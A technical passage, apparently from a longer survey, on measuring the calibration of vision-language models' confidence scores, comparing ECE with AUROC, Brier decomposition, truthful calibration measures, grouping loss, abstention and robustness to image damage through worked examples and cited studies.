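| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro had similar accuracy, so the 13-point difference in their calibration errors must come mainly from their confidence. In the results of 18 February 2026, the older GPT-5 Pro had an accuracy of 31.6% and a calibration error of 49%. GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy was 13 points higher and its calibration error was 11 points lower, a drop that higher accuracy with unchanged confidence would roughly explain.

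These errors are probably higher than they would be for the same models on ordinary questions, because the benchmark excludes questions that leading models could answer when it was built. Mistakes in the answer key may also raise them. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and Phan and colleagues partly replicated this. The results also combine questions with and without images, so they cannot show how well any of these models is calibrated on images.

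As of October 2026, there appear to be no published calibration errors for the newest models on image tasks. Gemini 4 Argon scores 55.4 and GPT-6 Astra 53.6 in Scale Labs' ranking on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark of reasoning about images and videos. Scale Labs gives a margin of error for each score but no calibration error. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, a model with either score that was 95% confident in every answer would have an ECE of about 40%, while one with a mean confidence of 60% could have an ECE as low as 5% or 6%.

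*VLM-UQBench* (2026) evaluates uncertainty measures on recent Gemini models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, but leaves the columns for measures based on token probabilities blank for those models.

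## Why a low error does not show that confidence separates right from wrong answers

A model that is right on 67% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.67 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help find the 33% of answers that are wrong. Its AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, is 0.5, because every pair is a tie and ties count half.

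### A low ECE on easy questions

Real models can have a low ECE even when their confidence barely separates right from wrong answers. Xiao and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to state its confidence on CLEVR, a set of counting questions about computer-generated scenes. The model's accuracy was 92.0% and its ECE was only 2.5%, but its AUROC was 0.517. Someone who rechecked its least confident answers first would find mistakes only slightly faster than someone who rechecked answers at random.

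The low ECE on CLEVR looks like a coincidence. The model's accuracy and ECE imply that its mean confidence there was between 89.5% and 94.5%. On DynaMath, a set of visual maths questions, its stated confidence also averaged about 93%, but its accuracy was only 48.6% and its ECE was above 40%. Its stated confidence is roughly the same on both sets, and the CLEVR questions happen to be easy enough for its accuracy to match.

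After Xiao and colleagues trained the model to improve its stated confidence, AUROC on CLEVR rose to 0.797 and accuracy to 93.5%, but ECE also rose, from 2.5% to 3.5%. Judged by ECE alone, the model was better before this training.

Some other figures in these results are hard to believe. On a set of geometry problems, the untrained model has an accuracy of 51.4%, an AUROC of 0.504 and an ECE of 77.3%. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, as that AUROC suggests, accuracy is about 51% at every confidence level. The gap between confidence and accuracy then can't be much larger than 51 points at any level, and neither can the ECE, which is an average of those gaps. The CLEVR figures don't have this inconsistency.

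Even when ECE is zero, confidence that separates right from wrong answers poorly can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.92, and 92 are right. The earlier cost rule accepts answers with confidence above 0.8, so it accepts all 100, and the 8 mistakes cost 5 units each, or 40 in total. Suppose another model gives 84 answers a confidence of 1, all of them right, and the other 16 a confidence of 0.5, with 8 of them right. It has the same accuracy and an ECE of zero, but the rule accepts the 84 right answers and refers the other 16 to a person at 1 unit each, or 16 in total.

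### Calculating AUROC

The worked example of 1,000 answers has 670 right answers and 330 wrong ones, which makes 221,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If every answer has its bin's mean confidence, the pairs divide as follows:

| Result of the comparison | Pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer has higher confidence | 100,325 | 100,325 |
| Equal confidence | 58,950 | 29,475 |
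| Wrong answer has higher confidence | 61,825 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 129,800, and dividing by the number of pairs gives an AUROC of 0.587, so this model's confidence carries a little information about which answers are right.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. If the model divided all its scores by 100, it would never be more than 1% confident, but its AUROC would still be 0.587. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) states more generally that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes AUROC. AUROC therefore cannot show whether 0.8 is a sensible threshold, or whether a person should believe a stated confidence of 95%.

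Temperature scaling can change the order of a matching model's confidences across photographs, because its effect on the top probability depends on all the captions' scores. Suppose three captions score 28, 26 and 10 on one photograph, and 28, 25 and 25 on another. At a temperature of 1, the model's confidence is 0.88 on the first photograph and 0.91 on the second. At a temperature of 2, it is 0.73 on the first and 0.69 on the second. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower AUROC slightly, although it leaves the answers unchanged.

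### The Brier score and its parts

As a formula, the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness) is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. A right answer at confidence 0.9 contributes 0.01, and a wrong one at the same confidence contributes 0.81.

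The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, it splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(\text{acc}_m-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $w_m$ is the bin's share of the answers and $\bar a$ is overall accuracy. Miscalibration is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between bins, so it is zero if every bin has the same accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. For the 1,000 answers, the Brier score is 0.0325 − 0.0051 + 0.2211 = 0.2485.

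The table compares these answers with two altered versions. One replaces each answer's confidence with the accuracy of its bin, and the other gives every answer a confidence of 0.67.

| Confidence scores | ECE | AUROC | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 0.587 | 0.0325 | 0.0051 | 0.2485 |
| Accuracy of each bin | 0 | 0.588 | 0 | 0.0051 | 0.2160 |
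| 0.67 for every answer | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.2211 |

ECE is the same for the two altered versions, but the Brier score is lower for the one that keeps the differences between bins. The advantage is small because the original confidence was barely informative. Perfect separation of right from wrong answers would give a resolution of 0.2211, and this model's resolution is about 2% of that. Some of that 2% is noise, since five bins with the same true accuracy would have an expected resolution of about 0.0009 by chance.

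The Brier score alone does not measure discrimination either. The original model has a higher AUROC than the constant model but a worse (higher) Brier score, because its miscalibration outweighs its resolution. The score also depends heavily on accuracy. A model that is right 92% of the time and always gives 0.92 has a Brier score of 0.074, which looks excellent beside 0.2485, but it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Reporting the three parts of the score separately avoids both problems.

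### Beating temperature scaling with a constant

Chidambaram and Ge (2024) show in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* that giving every answer the same confidence can beat established recalibration methods. They measured a standard image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, then used that accuracy as its confidence in every answer about 40,000 others.

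| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 85.14% | 0.18% | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The constant has by far the lowest ECE, and its 0.18% is only the difference in accuracy between the two sets of photographs. The other two measures show what the classifier lost, but they cover the probabilities of all 1,000 classes, and Chidambaram and Ge spread the remaining probability evenly over the classes the model did not choose. Part of the loss is therefore information about which other classes were plausible, not about which answers were right.

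Nobody would deploy this method, but readers of a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE could not rule out that its method was similar. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little or nothing else, and note that Guo and colleagues and Minderer and colleagues also focused on ECE in their main results. They don't dispute those papers' findings. They recommend reporting a loss such as the Brier score alongside the calibration error, and choosing a calibration error that matches the loss, which for the Brier score is the squared calibration error.

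Chidambaram and Ge also propose calibration-sharpness diagrams, which extend the reliability diagram to show calibration and overall predictive error together. Sharpness here is close to resolution in the Brier decomposition. Both altered versions of the 1,000 answers would have all their points on the diagonal of an ordinary reliability diagram. A histogram underneath would show that one of them uses a single confidence value, but not how much predictive information this loses. Chidambaram and Ge estimate their curves by kernel smoothing, and their Python package, sharpcal, draws the diagrams.

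### Misreporting can lower ECE

A model can have a lower expected ECE if its scores differ from the true probabilities, and a constant score is the extreme case. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) studies this problem. ECE is not truthful, because a truthful calibration measure is one for which the true probabilities give the lowest expected error.

In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose these are a model's chances of answering each question correctly, and its confidence scores match them exactly. Almost every score is then unique, so an ECE that groups answers by exact score compares almost every score with a single label of 0 or 1. The gap for a single answer is always at least 1/3, and the average is about 0.48. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 has only one group, and its expected ECE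 on 1,000 answers is about 0.013. A constant confidence of 0.51 is slightly miscalibrated, but its expected ECE is still only about 0.015.

Ordinary bins reduce this problem but do not remove it. With ten equal-width bins and 1,000 answers, the model that reports the true probabilities has an expected ECE of about 0.025, twice that of the model with constant confidence. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this difference to sampling bias, which is smaller for the constant model because all its answers fall in one bin.

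Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing all the scores with their average never raises ECE, or any other calibration measure then in use, on any test set. For ECE, this is because it can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Giving all 1,000 answers in the worked example their mean confidence of 0.84 would lower ECE from 0.175 to 0.170 but remove all discrimination between right and wrong answers.

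People who use ECE to choose among models, prompts or recalibration methods risk favouring whichever ones make the confidence scores more alike.

### Truthful calibration measures

Hartline and colleagues propose a truthful measure called averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). It works as follows:

1. Choose a cutoff $q$ at random between 0 and 1, and divide the answers into those with confidence below $q$ and those with confidence of at least $q$.
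2. In each group, add up confidence minus correctness over all the answers, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of answers.
4. Average the result over all possible cutoffs.

Unlike the usual squared calibration error, ATB never divides by the number of answers in a group. In the usual version, each bin adds about the same chance error however few answers it holds, so using fewer bins lowers the total. In ATB, a group's chance error is proportional to its size, so the total is the same however the cutoff divides the answers. Only real differences between the scores and the true probabilities can then raise the expected value.

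For the 1,000 answers, ATB is 0.0265. Replacing every score with 0.84 raises ATB to 0.0289 but lowers ECE. Small changes in the scores also change ATB only slightly, while they can make ECE jump.

However, a truthful measure can still be a poor measure of discrimination. In the example with true probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected ATB on 1,000 answers is 0.00024 when the model reports the true probabilities and 0.00025 when it always reports 0.5. The ATB of the constant has a standard deviation of about 0.00035 across test sets, so a single test could easily rank the two in the wrong order. Both values approach zero as the test set grows. ATB removes the incentive to misreport confidence, but measuring whether confidence separates right from wrong answers still requires AUROC or resolution.

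Confidence in a chosen answer needs a further correction, because changing the answer also changes what the test measures. Suppose photographs of a certain kind show a heron 50% of the time, an egret 40% and a stork 10%. If a model answers "heron" with confidence 0.5, its expected squared error from chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, divided by the number of answers. If it answers "egret" with confidence 0.4, the figure is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, divided by the same number, so the worse answer appears better calibrated.

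Lu and colleagues fix this by adding to the error the share of wrong answers divided by the number of answers. The two figures become 0.75 for "heron" and 0.84 for "egret", so the better answer now has the lower error. The correction is never larger than $1/n$, so it shrinks toward zero as the test grows. They also define truthful versions of the per-class error and of the error for the full set of probabilities.

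Their experiment suggests that truthful measures make comparisons more stable. They trained versions of one small image classifier on different parts of CIFAR-100 and computed the errors with 5 bins and with 2,000. Changing the number of bins reversed the relationship between calibration and predictive quality for the usual confidence-based error, but not for the truthful errors. This is encouraging, but it comes from one network design and one dataset, and the theory behind the stable order assumes that the models are already close to calibrated.

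These guarantees also require all the confidence scores to be fixed before anyone reveals which answers are right. An ordinary benchmark meets this condition, but a system that learns the outcome of each answer before giving the next does not. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of 100 coin flips and 54 come up heads. If it then gives 50% to eight later events that it knows will not happen, its record at 50% becomes 54 out of 108, which matches its forecast exactly. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure can prevent every such strategy and still distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts. They also construct measures for which the possible gain from misreporting is extremely small.

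### The same gap can matter more at high confidence

Another objection to ECE is that it counts gaps of the same size equally at any confidence level. Suppose a model's answers at confidence 0.999 are right 98% of the time. The gap is only 0.019, but the model makes 20 errors per 1,000 answers where its confidence implies one. At confidence 0.600, the same gap means an error rate of 41.9% instead of 40%, which few users would notice.

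Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore propose the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR), which weights each wrong answer by how unlikely the model's confidence made it:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

A wrong answer at confidence 0.6 adds 2.5 to the sum, and one at 0.999 adds 1,000. A calibrated model has an expected ratio of 1. A ratio of 20, as in the example at 0.999, means that a calibrated model would have to give about 20 times as many answers to produce these errors. For the 1,000 answers in the worked example, CSR is 3.1, and the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 accounts for 64% of CSR and 46% of ECE.

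A confident mistake can raise CSR sharply while barely changing ECE. If a model gives 1,000 answers at confidence 0.999999 and one is wrong, ECE is 0.001 and CSR is 1,000. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that, if a test set contains at least one wrong answer, then for any chosen limit some set of confidence scores gives an ECE below $1/n$ and a CSR above that limit. This sensitivity makes CSR useful where a confident mistake could be disastrous.

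Vision-language models often state a confidence of 100%, and one wrong answer at that confidence makes CSR infinite. Capping confidence avoids this, but the result then depends on the cap. With 1,000 answers, a wrong answer stated at 100% adds 1 to CSR if the cap is 0.999, and 100 if the cap is 0.99999.

A model can have a CSR of 1 without being calibrated. Suppose half its answers have confidence 0.9 and are right 85% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 80% of the time. Errors are 1.5 times as common as the confidence implies in the first half and 0.5 times as common in the second, so CSR is exactly 1, but the ECE is 0.125. CSR doesn't measure discrimination either, because the model that always gives 0.67 and is right 67% of the time also has a CSR of 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore pair CSR with confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of total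 confidence that belongs to right answers. For the 1,000 answers, this is 67.9%, barely above the ordinary accuracy of 67%.

They also convert CSR into a "risk probability", based on how many standard deviations it lies above 1. This is one minus a p-value, so it measures how surprising the errors would be from a calibrated model, not the probability that the model is overconfident. It can also overstate the evidence when few errors are expected. If a model gives 1,000 answers with 0.999 confidence and three are wrong, the risk probability is about 98%, which implies a p-value of about 2%, but a calibrated model would make three or more errors about 8% of the time.

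Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested a tree-based classifier on fifteen datasets. Its CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets before recalibration, ten after isotonic regression, and none after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression can set the probability for its top group of answers to exactly 1 when the few answers in that group all happened to be right. They attribute such results to methods designed around minimizing ECE, but isotonic regression minimizes squared error, so the results reflect a weakness of that method rather than of ECE. None of the classifiers tested was a vision-language model.

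Whether the claim that low-confidence answers account for most of the ECE holds also depends on the model. Most answering models give high confidence to nearly every answer, so most of their ECE comes from high-confidence answers.

### A different target curve for finding mistakes

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs*, argue that the diagonal of the reliability diagram is the wrong target for someone who mainly wants to find mistakes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and a user accepts answers scored above 0.8 and checks the rest. Then 90% of the accepted answers are right, but only 35% of the checked answers are wrong, so most of the answers the user checks are correct.

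Huang and colleagues replace the diagonal of the reliability diagram with an S-shaped curve. In one version, answers at confidence 0.8 should be right about 96% of the time and answers at 0.3 about 11% of the time. At the curve's steepest setting, every answer above 0.5 should be right and every answer below it wrong. They prove that, for a fixed distribution of confidence scores, their curve gives purer groups of right and wrong answers than the diagonal does.

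Calibrating a model can leave its ability to detect mistakes unchanged, so the paper's further claim that calibration inherently impairs this ability is too strong. Suppose a model follows the S-shaped curve, and we replace each confidence score with the model's accuracy at that score, so that 0.8 becomes 0.96 and 0.3 becomes 0.11. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is the same because the order of its answers has not changed.

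Their method can change the order because it adds information. A small network looks at the image, the chosen caption and the scores, and sets a separate temperature for each photograph. They trained it for CLIP on 16 labelled images per class, and compared it with methods that included FeatureClipping, a recent calibration method. In a separate test, they trained it on some classes and tested it on others. The table gives AUROC:

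| Images | CLIP | CLIP with FeatureClipping | CLIP with the new method | CLIP, unseen classes | New method, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.762 | 0.749 | 0.802 | 0.760 | 0.770 |
| Flowers | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.886 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| Satellite images | 0.650 | 0.685 | 0.788 | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| Aerial scenes | 0.779 | 0.781 | 0.808 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.915 | 0.854 | 0.859 |
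| Birds | 0.807 | 0.805 | 0.812 | 0.789 | 0.790 |

The calibration method changed average AUROC very little, from 0.779 to 0.785, while the new method raised it to 0.835. On the satellite images, a user who wanted to catch 90% of CLIP's mistakes would have had to recheck 74% of its right answers, and the new method reduced this to 47%. But the average gain on unseen classes was only 0.005, so most of the benefit depends on having labelled images of the same classes. The S-shaped curve may not account for all of the improvement, because on the aerial scenes a part of the training objective that does not involve the curve improved AUROC by itself.

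Confidence scores that follow the new curve also need relabelling before they are read as probabilities. An answer at confidence 0.75 would be right about 93% of the time. Under the earlier cost rule, accepting it would cost 0.35 units on average, but a user who took 0.75 literally would pay 1 unit to have a person check it.

### The case for ECE

ECE measures only whether confidence matches accuracy, which is narrower than what most of its critics want to measure. The Brier score can't measure this on its own. A forecaster who gives every fair coin flip a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but still has a Brier score of 0.25. Hartline and colleagues note that squared error is truthful but is not a calibration measure, because it need not approach zero for a calibrated model however large the test set. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge that part of ECE's appeal is that it targets calibration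 directly.

AUROC does not measure calibration, which can affect costs. With the original scores for the 1,000 answers, the cost rule accepts the 700 answers at 0.85 and 0.95. Of these, 205 are wrong, which costs 1,025 units, and checking the other 300 costs 300 more, for a total of 1,325. After each score is replaced with its bin's accuracy, no score is above 0.75, so a person checks every answer, for a total of 1,000 units. Recalibration therefore saves 325 units, while AUROC moves only from 0.587 to 0.588. The constant model with confidence 0.67 also costs 1,000 units, because the recalibrated scores discriminate too little to change any decision at this threshold.

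## Why calibration on average may fail for a group, a new condition or a single answer

Suppose a model answers questions about 1,000 street photographs, 700 from daylight and 300 from night, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.80:

| Photographs | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 700 | 644 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Night | 300 | 156 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
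| All | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The model is 12 points underconfident in daylight and 28 points overconfident at night, and the two errors cancel overall. Narrower bins can separate opposite errors that cancel inside a wide bin, but neither narrower bins nor more photographs would help here, because every answer has the same confidence. The tester can find the error only by recording the lighting and computing ECE for each group.

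Under the earlier cost rule (1 unit for a human check, 5 for an uncaught mistake), a confidence of 0.80 is the break-even point. Accepting all the answers gives a total of 1,000 units, because 200 are wrong, and checking them all gives the same total. Someone who knew each group's accuracy would reduce the total to 580 by accepting the daylight answers (280 units for 56 mistakes) and checking the 300 night answers (300 units).

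The overall ECE of 0 also depends on the mix of photographs. If 60% of a user's photographs were taken at night, the same model would have an accuracy of 68% and an ECE of 12%.

### Grouping loss

Grouping loss measures how much the chance of being right varies among answers with the same confidence. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. Exactly 60% of them have it, but the rate could be 100% in one half of the group and 20% in the other.

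Let $q$ be the probability that the answer to one particular input is right, and $a(\hat P)$ the accuracy of all answers with the same confidence $\hat P$. With unlimited data, the Brier score then splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat P - a(\hat P))^2\right]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(q - a(\hat P))^2\right]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[q(1-q)\right]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

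If lighting is the only thing that affects accuracy in the street photographs, the grouping loss is 0.7 × 0.12² + 0.3 × 0.28² = 0.0336. The Brier score of 0.16 is the sum of 0 for miscalibration, 0.0336 for grouping and 0.1264 that would remain if every confidence equalled $q$. Ordinary recalibration cannot reduce the grouping loss here, because it replaces 0.80 with the same new number for daylight and night photographs.

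Nobody knows $q$ for each input, so the full grouping loss is not measurable from ordinary test data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead estimate a lower bound:

1. Sort the answers into confidence bins.
2. Within each bin, use half the images to find regions that differ in accuracy. A decision tree does this from the network's internal features.
3. Measure each region's accuracy on the other half of the images.
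4. Average the squared differences between the regions' accuracies and the bin's accuracy.
5. Subtract the part that chance would produce, and the part that arises because each bin mixes different confidence scores.

The result is a lower bound because accuracy can also vary inside a region.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most of the networks had a substantial amount on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. After isotonic regression, ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated on these renditions overall but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. From looking at the images, the researchers suggest that the regions differ in how realistic the images are or in the type of rendition. They saw the same effects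 on digitally corrupted photographs.

None of these 15 networks was a vision-language model. The closest was a text model that sorts questions into topics named by the user, much as CLIP sorts photographs by caption. It showed grouping loss on topics absent from its training, but no evidence of it on familiar topics. These results suggest that calibration is most likely to hide group errors when the inputs are unfamiliar. A small lower bound on familiar inputs is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed regions where these errors occur.

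### Why nobody can test every group

A tester could keep dividing the photographs by lighting, weather, camera, subject and other features. But twenty yes-or-no features define more than a million combinations, and a useful estimate of accuracy takes about 100 answers in each. False alarms also become more likely with more groups, as they do with more bins. With 20 groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

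Answers can be divided into smaller and smaller groups, with no natural stopping point before the single answer. If each photograph has one right answer and the model always gives it the same reply, $q$ is 1 or 0 for every photograph, and the whole Brier score of 0.16 in the street example counts as grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that guarantees for individuals are impossible in general.

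The important groups are those that someone can recognise before knowing whether the answer is right, such as night photographs or images from a particular scanner. The tester should choose them before looking at the results and report each group's size. In the street example, the 300 night photographs give a 95% interval for accuracy of 0.46 to 0.58, which is enough to show that a confidence of 0.80 is too high.

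### Noise and blur

A new condition, such as a dirty lens, is a group that the original test set did not contain. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested how damaged images affected the stated confidence of three models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered 36 everyday and 29 deliberately difficult questions about photographs, then answered them again with the images degraded by noise, blur or JPEG compression at five levels of severity.

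On the everyday questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage increased, while average confidence stayed fairly stable and always above accuracy. For example, GPT-4V correctly described a sheep's ear tag with 95% confidence. After the researchers added noise to the image, it said there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. ECE tended to rise with severity for every model and every kind of damage, though the rise was very small for blur and compression. The trend was clearer on the difficult questions, where a straight-line fit to severity explained between 68% and 95% of the variation in ECE.

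The consistent direction is better evidence than any single value, because with 36 answers and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of accuracy is about 7 points. The high percentages for the straight lines show that ECE rose steadily but don't measure how much it rose, and each line has only a few points.

The models also answered thirteen counting questions, such as how many birds were in a flock, by giving a range that they were 95% confident contained the true number. In most conditions, fewer than 25% of the ranges contained the true number. The models' best guesses were often reasonably close, but their ranges were far too narrow.

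In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a score based on token probabilities. As they added more noise to the parts of an image that contained the evidence for the answer, accuracy fell sharply but mean confidence hardly changed.

Their score averages the negative log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step, so it is not a probability and cannot be used directly to compute ECE. They write that a lower value means greater certainty, but the formula implies the reverse. With two candidate tokens, the score is 0.69 if each has probability 0.5, and 2.31 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The experiment is evidence that this score is insensitive to damage, but it does not measure calibration error.

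### Low light

The most extreme failure is in Ferdous's study of small models, which included altered copies of 100 food photographs. Five kinds of alteration, including blur, glare and compression, left Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy at 87% or higher. Darkening the photographs and adding noise eventually reduced it to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

| Photographs | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after temperature scaling |
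|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| 50% brightness | 99% | 10.3% | 0.7% |
| 30% brightness | 92% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| 15% brightness | 22% | 65.0% | 75.6% |

Mean stated confidence fell by only about 3 points, to 87%, in the darkest photographs. At 30% brightness, accuracy had fallen towards this nearly constant confidence, so ECE was lower than on the original photographs, and a tester who stopped at that brightness might conclude that poor light improves calibration.

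For the last column, Ferdous fitted a temperature to separate original photographs and used it for every condition. The model was underconfident on the originals, with about 90% confidence and 99% accuracy, so the fitted temperature was 0.5, which raises confidence. For a single confidence score, this squares the odds. A confidence of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 81 to 1, or 0.988, which is close to the accuracy on the originals. In the darkest photographs, the same correction raises 0.87 to about 0.98, which increases the calibration error.

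Ferdous reports this as a failure in severe low light, but the correction also increased ECE in four more of the 19 conditions. Accuracy was 93% or lower in all five, so this is expected, because raising confidence from 0.90 to 0.988 helps only if accuracy is above about 94%. No temperature could have calibrated the model in the darkest photographs, where accuracy was 22%, because a temperature can bring a single confidence above 0.5 closer to 0.5 but never below it.

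Token probability did not provide a warning either. It fell by about 6 points, and its ECE was 60.6%. In the darkest photographs, its AUROC was 0.62 (interval 0.48 to 0.75), compared with 0.68 for stated confidence, so it lost the advantage it had in the other conditions. The accuracy of SmolVLM, the second small model, also fell, from 97% to 42%, while its mean token probability was still 84%.

The collapse in low light is much firmer evidence than the AUROCs on the original photographs, which rest on a single mistake. The model made 78 mistakes on the darkest set of 100 photographs, and the interval for its accuracy is 14% to 30%. But the darkness was artificial and all the photographs showed food, so a model may fail at a different brightness on real night photographs. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before sending an image to the model, which is sensible because neither confidence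 score revealed the problem.

Newer models can also be confidently wrong on an unusual task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compares how well people and four models tell real legal evidence from synthetic evidence. For all four models, higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 and 29% at level 7, which it chose for 776 items. Qwen3-VL fell from 66% to 21%, and Gemini-3-Flash from 72% to 55%. A recalibration curve that cannot fall as stated confidence rises cannot correct this reversed order. At best, it can give all the answers the same confidence.

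### Allowing the model to decline

A model that cannot give a reliable confidence score might still recognise that an image is too poor to answer. Wang and Nalisnick (2026) tested this in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* by asking several models to sort 1,000 noisy photographs into ten categories. An earlier version, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), describes the test in detail. With the ordinary prompt, accuracy fell as the noise increased. When told to answer "unknown" if an image was ambiguous, the models declined more of the noisier images and were right much more often on those they did answer.

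Allowing the answer "unknown" also helped with images that did not belong in the task. When asked whether a picture of random lines was a normal or abnormal heart trace, a small Qwen model classified it as normal and described waves that were not there. When the prompt allowed "unknown", the same model responded that the picture did not resemble a heart trace. Larger and newer models sometimes did not choose a category even when the prompt did not offer that option. Wang and Nalisnick attribute the confident errors to the models' tendency to follow instructions strictly, since an instruction to choose a category does not allow for an uncertain answer.

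This method failed on galaxy images, which require specialist knowledge. To predict where the method will work, Wang and Nalisnick had a model describe each image several times with random sampling. The descriptions of a noisy photograph varied, which suggests that the model could detect the ambiguity. Human annotators disagreed about the spiral arms of one galaxy, but the model's descriptions of it hardly varied. This check needs no labelled images, but it detects only ambiguity that affects the model's descriptions.

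Declining to answer can restore calibration but lose many correct answers. Suppose the model in the street example declines 250 of the 300 night photographs and answers 40 of the other 50 correctly. Its accuracy on the night photographs it answers is now 80%, so its ECE on them is zero. Without the option to decline, it would have answered 156 night photographs correctly, so it has lost 116 correct answers.

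Borszukovszki and colleagues found some support for this approach in their experiment, where refusals did not count towards ECE. GPT-4V refused far more of the difficult questions than the other two models and had the lowest ECE. Refusals may not fully explain its low ECE, because all three models refused the everyday questions with noise about equally often, and GPT-4V still had the lowest ECE.

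### Training a model to state its confidence

The other approach is to train the model itself. VL-Calibration, the method that Xiao and colleagues developed, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each training question, a formula gives each reply a reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. The model describes the image, reasons about it and states the visual and reasoning scores described earlier, whose harmonic mean is its overall confidence. The reward is

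$$R = \lambda_1 y - \lambda_2 (c - y)^2 - \lambda_3 (c_{\text{vis}} - s)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is the overall confidence, $c_{\text{vis}}$ is the visual confidence, and $s$ is an estimate of how certain the model was about the image. The three weights $\lambda$ set the importance of each part.

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.21 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 at a confidence of 1, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. Du and colleagues also trained a model with a confidence reward that lacks this property. Part of that reward adds the confidence for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. With a 70% chance of success, the expected value of that part is 0.4 times the confidence, which is highest at 1. It encourages a model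 to separate likely successes from likely failures, but also to be overconfident about the likely successes.

The third term is harder to set up because the training data have no labels for whether the image description is right. Xiao and colleagues replace the missing label with a score $s$, based on two measurements. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. They also measure how spread out the word probabilities are with the full image, since a narrow spread suggests certainty. The score is high when the change is large and the spread is small.

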